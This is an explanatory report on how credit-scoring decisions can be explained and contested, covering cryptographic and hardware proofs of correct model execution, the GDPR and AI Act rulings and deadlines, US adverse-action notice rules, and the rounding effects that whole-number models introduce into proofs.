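# Explainable and contestable decisions under trustless computation

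## What do explainability, contestability and trustless computation mean?

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Researchers in law, ethics and design ask what these organisations owe the people they decide about. They usually answer that people are owed an explanation of the decision and a way to dispute it. Cryptographers and hardware engineers study how an outsider can be sure that a computation ran as promised, even if the operator wants to cheat. This is a separate problem, and an organisation can solve either one without solving the other.

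Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank runs her file through a credit-scoring model, the score falls below the bank's cut-off, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the bank cannot show her the model, because a scoring company owns it and keeps its weights secret (the weights are the numbers, learned from past borrowers, that turn a file into a score). The bank can give her a valid mathematical proof that the company's model ran on her file, unaltered, and produced that score. This rules out the possibility that the bank invented the score or used a harsher model than the official one. But she still does not know why she was refused, and she has no obvious way to get the decision changed.

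She is the affected person here. The bank is the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the output to decide about her. The scoring company is the model owner, though often one firm is both deployer and model owner.

### Understanding a decision and changing it

Explainability is the ability of a system, and of the people running it, to give an understandable account of the reasons for a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition based on content, which is information about the system's logic, core parameters and specific purposes. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to dispute a decision and have it reviewed and changed. The paper's working definition is wider, since it also lets operators and third parties challenge a decision, and it includes control over input data and audits among the means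 of doing so.

In an interview study, 14 experts on AI regulation and design sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into piles of their own choosing. They often put the explanation cards into a single pile with a title such as "transparency", but split the contestation cards among control, appeals, rectification, judicial remedies and auditing. Some of the experts had never encountered the term "contestability". It covers lawsuits and letters to an ombudsperson, individual complaints and class actions, so a bank that calls its decisions "contestable" tells people little about how they can contest them.

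There are also two kinds of explanation. A descriptive explanation shows how the model got from the applicant's file to a refusal, and a normative one, or justification, gives the reasons why it is acceptable to refuse people on that basis. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision has to preserve, adopts the same distinction and ties it to contestability, because nobody can contest a rule or an input that no one wrote down. It adds that a good record does not create a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

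A decision would be explainable but not contestable if the bank gave the applicant the whole annotated scoring formula but employed nobody with the power to reopen her case. The reverse can also happen. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a loan applicant can object to a refusal whatever the reason for it. If a loan officer then rereads her file and approves the loan, the applicant has contested the decision successfully without learning anything about the model.

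People easily confuse both with recourse, which is advice on how to get a different decision next time. A bank offers recourse when it tells an applicant, "we would have approved you if you earned $5,000 more." *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Recourse also assumes that the refusal was sound and that the bank and applicant are cooperating. An applicant who contests a decision suspects that something went wrong, and the bank may prefer that she not find out.

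*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally defines what it means for a decision to be correct or wrong. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is normatively correct if it matches *y*. Nobody knows *y* in advance, so a careful lender would use *p(x)*, the true probability of repayment for a person with her features *x*, and approve whenever *p(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ* that reflects how much risk the lender accepts. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct. In practice, the bank runs an estimated model *p̂* on the features it has on record, *x̃*, and approves if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*.

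Errors can arise in any of the gaps. Her record may be wrong, so that *x̃* differs from *x*. The model may be inaccurate for people like her, so that *p̂* differs from *p*. Even if the record and the model are both right, the features may leave out something that matters about her. Freiesleben and colleagues match a kind of evidence to each error. For the first, it is proof that a recorded value is false and that the true one would change the decision. For the second, it is a finding that other models, trained by the same process and equally accurate, give different predictions for her case. For the third, it is overruling evidence from outside the feature set. The bank's proof in the loan case addresses none of these errors, because it shows only that the bank computed *p̂(x̃)* correctly.

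Their framework requires the bank to follow only its own principles. An applicant who thinks *τ* is too strict, or that lenders should not score people this way at all, has to argue on other grounds.

### Three things to challenge

Leofante and colleagues sort challenges by what they are about. Write *M* for the model and *x* for the input. A person can contest the output *M(x)*, or the way *M* got from *x* to that output, or *M* as a whole. Their illustration is a toy loan model with three rules:

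- a person who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed;
- continuously employed people get the loan;
- everyone else does not.

Suppose the refused woman has a job and took a career break. To contest the output, she can bring evidence that her employer encouraged the break for training, and ask for a different answer. To contest the reasoning, for example by objecting that the model treats parental leave as a lapse in employment, she has to see the rules that applied to her. A bank manager or a regulator could challenge the whole model without referring to a particular applicant, because they could read the first rule and see that its strict idea of continuous employment may be biased.

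Each object calls for a different amount of disclosure. A person can contest the output without an explanation, although having one makes for a better argument. Leofante and colleagues hold that contesting the reasoning requires a local explanation (about this case), and contesting the model requires a global one (about all cases). Keeping a model secret therefore leaves challenges to the output more or less open but hinders challenges to the reasoning and the model.

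Not everyone would call all three contestability. Huang and Grote use the word only for challenges to individual decisions and place complaints about the whole model under justification. They separate the two on practical grounds, because whether a model is fit for use is a statistical question about its track record, which experts have to answer. Developers have to prove that the model is fit, whereas in an individual dispute the affected person has to find the error. The broader usage is more convenient for discussing what people cannot find out when a model is secret, because a regulator's challenge meets the same obstacle as the applicant's.

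In practice, explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method generates them after the model has produced its output. The two most common types are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it raised or lowered the output. LIME, a common method, calculates these scores by fitting a simple linear model to the real model's behaviour around the person's case. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have flipped the decision, such as the $5,000 of extra income.

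How much these explanations help an affected person is disputed. Freiesleben and colleagues are pessimistic. If LIME indicates that asking for a bigger loan would have raised the applicant's chances, she might reasonably take such an absurd-looking result as proof that the model is broken. They prove that, even if her intuition is right and the linear fit is close enough, the conflict shows only that the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near her case. Counterfactuals do slightly better, because a conflict with the expectation that similar people get similar decisions shows that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby. But her own refusal may still be correct, and most models have errors somewhere.

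Huang and Grote find counterfactuals more useful than Freiesleben and colleagues do, partly because they set a lower bar (enough evidence to trigger a review, rather than grounds to overturn the decision) and partly because they have discrimination in mind. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is a strong opening to a complaint. But such a counterfactual can be hard to obtain. Being a white man might have helped an applicant even if being white or being a man alone would not have, so a proper check has to cover combinations of suspect features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Many counterfactuals are also true of the same decision, and the deployer chooses which one to send, so it can pick a harmless one. Producing explanations that make a biased model look fair is called fairwashing.

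### Trustless computation

Trustless computation is computation whose correctness or secrecy does not depend on the operator's honesty. Users instead trust mathematics, hardware or a network of machines. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles* reports on a text in which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and two co-authors urge developers to build systems that rely on "math and consensus, not on people or platforms".

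The term "trustless computation" covers two separate guarantees. An integrity guarantee assures people that the stated program ran on the stated input without alteration. A confidentiality guarantee assures them that specified parties cannot see the data, the model or the intermediate steps. A public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and check, provides integrity but not confidentiality. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes how every node verifies each instruction and anyone can audit the results. If the scoring company ran its model openly on such a chain, the applicant could check her score exactly, but her neighbours could also check it and read her income, and the company's competitors could copy the model's weights.

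Designers combine several tools to get one guarantee or both. A commitment is a short published string that fixes a hidden value so that nobody can swap it later. The scoring company might publish one for its weights in January; if it quietly retrains the model in March, the new weights will not match the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about that data. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, someone with the proof, the output and the commitment can check, without seeing the weights or the inputs, that the committed model produced the output. The bank in the loan case offers this kind of proof.

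Enclaves use hardware to achieve trustless computation. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's own operator should be unable to read or change, and an attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running inside it. *MammothDP* (2026), a paper on training private models in enclaves, explains that isolation protects the data even when an adversary controls the rest of the machine, and that attestation lets data owners check the code before they send their data. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for fair-lending reports, describes enclaves as the dominant approach in industry today for banks that have to prove compliance without revealing data.

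Computation can also run on data that stays hidden throughout. With homomorphic encryption, a server works on encrypted inputs and returns an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of the data that is meaningless by itself, and they compute the answer jointly. Unlike a public blockchain, homomorphic encryption on its own hides the applicant's file from the server but doesn't assure her that the server ran the right model.

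A smart contract is a program that a blockchain stores and runs. No single party can stop or edit it unless its authors gave someone that power in the code. The bank could put its lending rule in a smart contract, so that a score below the cut-off automatically leads to a refusal and no employee can make an exception, whether for a friend or for the applicant.

### Where the trust goes

The term "trustless" is an overstatement. The best-known version of this criticism is in *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020), which draws on a sociological distinction between trust and confidence. To trust someone is to choose to be vulnerable to a person who could let you down. Confidence is the settled expectation that a system will behave as it always has, which is how most passengers feel about planes. On this account, a blockchain produces confidence because its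 code is open, its mathematics can be checked, and it pays the people who run it for following the rules. But people still write the code and run the machines, so the confidence lasts only as long as they behave properly.

De Filippi and colleagues note that, as of September 2019, three groups of miners (the operators who add new entries to the ledger) controlled nearly half the computing power securing Bitcoin, and two groups controlled nearly half of Ethereum's. They also describe how a mismatch between two versions of the Bitcoin software split the network in two in 2013, and the largest mining groups agreed among themselves to return to the older version. This was probably sensible, but it meant that a handful of people decided which ledger counted. Core developers, who accept or reject changes to the code, also have influence, as do holders of the currency and regulators. In *How to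 Govern the Confidence Machine?*, de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) conclude that each new technology shifts the problem of trust in a new direction without removing it. Hu and colleagues make a similar concession in their definition of trustlessness, writing that it "often merely relocates trust" to code, hardware or governance.

Outside blockchains, too, trustless computation still requires some trust. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking the outputs of commercial AI services, an enclave moves the trust to "the chip vendor's root keys, firmware and side-channel resistance" (a side channel is a leak through something like timing or power use). *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a study of zero-knowledge auditing, notes that one bug in the processor's internal code, or one side-channel attack, can break an enclave's integrity and confidentiality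 together. Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust, though someone still has to trust the software that makes and checks them.

Relying on a chip maker instead of the bank is still a real improvement for a woman seeking a loan, if the danger is that the bank will cheat. *FlashProve-Next* remarks that signed receipts in general are statements by the very party whose cheating one wants to detect, and this applies to a signed statement from the bank that it ran the model properly. A chip maker has no stake in whether she gets the loan.

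Hu and colleagues, who study AI agents that run on blockchains and in enclaves, observe that this infrastructure can guarantee tamper-resistant execution of an unreliable agent. They add that preventing outside interference arguably makes the agent's mistakes more harmful. A credit model is much simpler, but the same concern applies. If the bank's file confuses the applicant with someone of the same name who defaulted, an enclave will keep the mistake private, a proof will certify the resulting score, and a smart contract will carry out the refusal.

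## What does the law require to be explained, and to whom?

A borrower refused a loan in the European Union has rights mainly under two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems in sensitive fields such as lending, hiring and policing. In the United States, a 1974 lending law would entitle her to reasons whether a computer or a loan officer turned her down.

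Under these laws, a bank must provide reasons, records, access to information and people who can step in, often to different recipients. None of the laws requires the bank to prove that it ran its model correctly.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR calls the affected person a "data subject" and the organisation that decides why and how to process her data a "controller". The controller can be the deployer, the model owner or both.

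Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A controller may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on the contract or her consent must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

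She needs information to use these rights. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to know that an automated decision was made and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for her. The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides how courts read the law but is not binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained.

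The word "solely" was also hard to apply, because credit scoring usually involves two firms. An agency calculates the score and a lender refuses the loan. The agency can say it decided nothing, and the lender can say it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and outlined its general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency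 would owe the applicant no explanation and the lender would generally have none to give.

After *SCHUFA*, a scoring agency cannot avoid Article 22 by leaving the final refusal to someone else. The ruling does not help a person whose score played only a minor part in the decision. If the bank runs a licensed model on its own computers, as in the loan example, the duty to explain stays with the bank as controller, although it may need the scoring company's help to write the explanation.

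### A refused phone contract

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22), a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B had already given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the law by withholding the information, or at least by failing to explain adequately why it could not provide it.

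That decision became final, but CK still got nothing. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that D&B had done enough, even though the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that D&B had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
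- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (an age band, for example).

The expert also wanted D&B to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With that list she could check whether D&B had told her the truth.

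The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the information D&B gave CK showed her to have very good credit, yet the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court observed that if the law did not let people verify what they were told, any controller could give them false information and the right of access would be worthless. It put a long set of questions to the Court of Justice, which answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK won her case against D&B.

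### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice began by comparing how the GDPR's official language versions express "meaningful" and "logic". For "meaningful", the Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful" and the Romanian version one meaning "relevant", while the German and English terms can suggest that the information is both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to meet all of them. For "logic", it drew on the Czech and Polish versions, which refer to "procedure" and "principles" respectively.

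The Court held that the information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22 to respond to a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore found that Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data.

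A controller cannot meet its duty to explain a decision just by sending the person a complex formula, which most people could not understand, or a detailed description of every step, which would not be concise. Following earlier guidance from European data protection authorities, the Court of Justice added that a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. But it cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse for explaining nothing. At the least, the person should be able to tell which of her data went into the decision.

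The expert listed the formula as essential because nobody can recalculate a score without it. The judges focused on whether CK could understand and dispute the result, and a formula alone is of little use for that. They did not rule out a court ordering a controller to disclose one.

For credit profiles, the EU Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment contains no rule about which counterfactual the controller has to choose. D&B could truthfully tell CK that a longer time at her address would have changed the result and leave out that a different sex would also have changed it.

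The Court of Justice gave her less help with verification than the Vienna court had hoped for. It said she can check her personal data through the general right of access in Article 15. If D&B had sent the phone operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she is entitled to see that profile, and D&B would have to explain how it arrived at the result. But the court did not endorse the list of other people's scores, or name any other way for an affected person to check an explanation herself. Although the words "actually applied" entitle her to a true explanation, she still has to trust the controller or persuade an authority to investigate. A cryptographic proof tying the explanation to the model could supplement the legal right here.

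### When the controller claims a trade secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data if that access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a national law to exclude access to trade secrets in every case. The right of access should not harm the rights of others, including their trade secrets, but the preamble adds that protecting those rights should not mean refusing to give the person any information. Somebody has to weigh the two interests in each case, and a national legislature cannot decide the result in advance.

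The controller also cannot decide for itself what to withhold. If D&B believes that CK's explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it CK may see. In an earlier case about personal data in litigation, the Court had already allowed national judges to look at disputed material before ordering full or partial disclosure, provided they went no further than necessary. In CK's case, it applied the same approach to trade secrets.

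The law can require people who handle the material to keep it secret. The GDPR imposes a duty of professional secrecy on the staff of data protection authorities, which continues after they leave. For trade secret lawsuits, a separate EU directive requires that national courts be able to restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group and publish a redacted judgment. The group must include at least one person from each side and the lawyers. The Vienna court had raised this directive as a possible model for CK's case.

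The outcome is tolerable for a scoring company, which can argue for withholding its formula from the applicant and competitors, but not from the authority or court that judges the claim. How well the applicant fares depends on how well that body understands credit models. At worst, she receives a short summary and an assurance that somebody else has looked at the rest.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places its main duties on "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. In the loan example, the scoring company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but not financial fraud detection.

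A bank cannot take its credit model out of the AI Act's high-risk category by having an employee approve each result. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends only on its intended purpose, not on human involvement. Under the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22. The AI Act exempts from the high-risk category systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, and providers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies. But a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, so a credit model would not qualify.

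Article 12 requires the scoring company to build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life. Under Article 13, the company must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output. It must also give the bank instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain an output. The applicant is not entitled to these instructions.

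Article 14, on human oversight, requires the scoring company to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank to give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, so an employee who can see a mistaken score but has no permission to overrule it would not be enough.

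Both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, the scoring company under Article 19 and the bank under Article 26. Banks and other financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. According to the summary in *Article 26*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, deployers must also cooperate with authorities and tell individuals that they are subject to AI-assisted decisions.

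These logs may be of limited use to an applicant. Article 12 requires them to cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's performance, but it does not require enough detail to reconstruct a particular refusal. Regulators can demand the logs, but the Act gives the applicant no right to see them. Six months is also a short time to keep them, given that CK was still in litigation more than five years after her first court victory. Still, a system that deliberately keeps no record of its operation would not meet even these modest requirements.

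### The dates after the Omnibus

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

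The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. A bank that uses a credit model in October 2026 therefore has no duty under the AI Act to keep the model's logs or appoint a competent person to oversee it, though other laws may require something similar.

Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the date the first unit went on the market counts for all later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

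### Does the right to an explanation already apply?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right does not cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure.

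The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because the decision need not be solely automated. If a loan officer considers a model's score, talks to the applicant and turns her down, she might have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly covers decisions that fall outside the GDPR because a human was involved. The explanation may be less detailed, however, because the bank has to describe the part the system played in its decision, which does not clearly include how the system produced the score.

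Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The European Parliament and Council did not change its wording or add it to the list of provisions with a later date. Going by the text, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. *Article 86*, on the independent reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, and *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), give the same date. The manual predates the amendments, so it shows only the original timetable.

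Commentary since July is less clear. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, states that the delay is limited to Chapter III, which supports the earlier date. But *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the whole legal framework for high-risk systems is postponed and does not mention Article 86, so a reader could conclude that the right to an explanation is postponed too.

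Article 86's early start date is less valuable than it looks because the postponed sections of the law include the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A bank could argue that no credit model is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. The applicant could reply that the article refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring.

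The exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. Its wording exempts operators of older, unchanged systems from the whole Act, not just Chapter III, except for the bans on certain practices. Any credit model in use today was on the market before December 2027, so a literal reading would leave Article 86 in force but covering almost no systems. A court might prefer a narrower reading, since the preamble describes the exemption as protecting products already on sale from new requirements and certification, and explaining a decision does not require a new product. Article 86 therefore most likely applies now, but a person refused a loan this month may not be able to enforce it.

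This uncertainty does not affect the GDPR rights, though they may change too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a second set of amendments that would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A controller could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. In mid-August 2026, Kowalski reported that a European Parliament committee had yet to decide on the proposal and that further negotiations were likely. Until the EU adopts it, the existing text applies as interpreted in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*.

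### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit generally has to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving her completed application. This "adverse-action notice" has to include either the specific reasons or a statement that she can ask for them, and she does not have to show that a machine made the decision.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give its principal reasons. It is not enough to tell her that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, even when their link to creditworthiness is obscure, so a car lender might have to give "age of automobile" as a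 reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

Lenders can choose among several methods for picking the principal reasons. For example, they can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 10 points for length of employment and 20 for existing debt. People who just passed averaged 30 and 35, so employment is her biggest shortfall. All applicants averaged 18 and 34, which makes debt the biggest. Both answers are accurate, and in a model with dozens of factors, the choice of method can determine which ones the lender tells her about.

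The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed machine learning in a 2022 circular. It took the position that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are, and may not use an algorithm if they cannot do so. The bureau withdrew a large batch of its guidance in May 2025, so an applicant would do better to base a complaint on the Act and Regulation B, which bind lenders whether or not the circular stands.

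An American applicant therefore gets reasons sooner than CK did, and without having to prove how the lender reached its decision. But the notice contains less information than the European judges expect a controller to provide, and the Act gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

### Who owes what to whom

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can also obtain all the information it needs for its work, even when someone claims a trade secret. Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Much of that documentation will not exist until the postponed duties begin. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's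 *Remedies and penalties*, but the article does not entitle them to a new decision.

The AI Act dates in the table are for a credit model and do not account for the exemption for systems already on the market.

| Legal basis | Who owes it | To whom | What it calls for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 15(1) | Controller | Affected person | Access to her personal data | Already applies |
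| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Controller | Affected person | Reasons: the procedure and principles actually applied | Already applies |
| GDPR, Art. 22(3) | Controller | Affected person | Power to intervene: human review and a chance to contest | Already applies |
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h), if the controller claims a trade secret | Controller | Regulator or court | Access to the disputed information | Already applies |
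| GDPR, Art. 58(1)(e) | Controller | Regulator | Access to all information needed for its work | Already applies |
| AI Act, Arts. 12 and 19 | Provider | Regulator | Records: automatic logs, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Art. 13 | Provider | Deployer | Information for interpreting the output | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Art. 14 | Provider | Deployer | Power to intervene: the means to override or stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
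| AI Act, Art. 26 | Deployer | Regulator | Records: logs, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Art. 26 | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that an AI system is involved | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Art. 77 | Provider or deployer, through the market surveillance authority | Bodies protecting fundamental rights | Access to documentation | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Reasons: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on the text, but its reach is uncertain |
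| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Affected person | Reasons: the principal factors behind the refusal | Already applies |

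## What do cryptographic and hardware guarantees prove, and what do they hide?

The bank could prove that it ran its model correctly in several ways, though no law requires it to. These methods hide different things from different people. The computing time they add ranges from a few per cent to almost a hundred times what the model itself takes to run.

### How a proof of inference works

To prove an inference, which is a run of the model that turns an input into an output, the scoring company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights *W*. The company needs this commitment to be both "binding" (nobody can alter its content later) and "hiding" (the content stays secret), as defined in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025).

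It then rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. The circuit uses whole numbers that wrap round to zero at a large prime *p*, as the hours on a clock wrap round at twelve. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the claim as *C(x, w) = y*, where *C* is the circuit, *x* the public input, *y* the output and *w* a secret called the witness. In the loan case, the witness is the set of weights, and the company claims to know weights *W* that match the published commitment and give *f(W, x) = y* for the applicant's file *x*.

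Neural networks also contain steps that are neither additions nor multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

To let the verifier check all this without redoing the work, the prover encodes the record of the whole run as a polynomial and commits to it. If the run broke a rule anywhere, this polynomial differs from any that would satisfy the rules, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The verifier therefore tests a point chosen at random. With a degree of 1,000 and two billion possible points, a run that broke a rule has about one chance in two million of passing a single test, and real systems use far larger sets of points. The prover can also derive the random choices from a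 hash of the proof so far, so that anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the bank.

The file can also be kept secret, which matters if the proof goes to someone who should not read the file. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation one layer at a time and keeps both the weights and the input hidden. The verifier gets the output, the proofs, the commitment to the weights, and a hash of the values passed from each layer to the next. Because each layer has its own proof, different machines can produce the proofs at the same time.

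A proof system should be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always convince the verifier, and sound, meaning that a dishonest prover almost never can. For *Sable*, a system for proving the output of language models, Solberg (2026) reports a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, assuming an ideal hash function. A proof that has to keep the weights secret must also be zero-knowledge, and Sable's proofs are not. Each one reveals some values from inside the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. A scoring company that needs to keep its model secret could not use Sable in its present form.

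Even a perfect proof does not show which model the commitment belongs to. If the company published commitments to both its official model and a harsher one, a proof against either would verify. The applicant needs a public statement of which commitment belongs to the model the bank says it uses, and she must check her proof against that commitment. She also needs to know that *x* was her own file.

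### The proved model is a rounded model

Circuits work with whole numbers, but models normally compute in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Solberg points out that floating-point inference can give different results for the same inputs, depending on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. Anyone who wants a proof therefore has to replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and exact rounding rules.

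Suppose a toy credit model gives a weight of 0.434 to one feature and 0.294 to another, and approves scores above 0.5. An applicant with values of 0.80 and 0.53 scores 0.503 and gets the loan. To avoid decimals, the company rounds the weights to two places, then multiplies the weights and the applicant's values by 100, which makes the cut-off 5,000. Her score is now 43 × 80 + 29 × 53 = 4,977, so the model refuses her. A proof of this refusal would be valid, because the rounded model did produce it. Keeping more digits makes such flips rarer, but they can still happen to applicants very close to the cut-off.

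The numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around. If *p* were 101, then 60 + 90 would equal 49, and a dishonest prover could pass off 49 as the correct sum. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because small numbers make proofs fast. Much of Solberg's paper consists of bounds showing that no quantity in the model can reach that prime.

Rounding measurably affects language models. When Solberg converted the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B to whole numbers, its top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The effect on practical tests was smaller, with two related models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, losing at most 1.6 percentage points on a multiple-choice exam and 1.7 on school mathematics problems.

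FlashProve, a prototype that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, has the same problem. Its developers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's top choices. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, no reply matched at every token. This shows only that the two versions behave differently, not that a provider cheated. So the bank has to make its decisions with the whole-number model, because a proof about that model is no evidence about a floating-point one.

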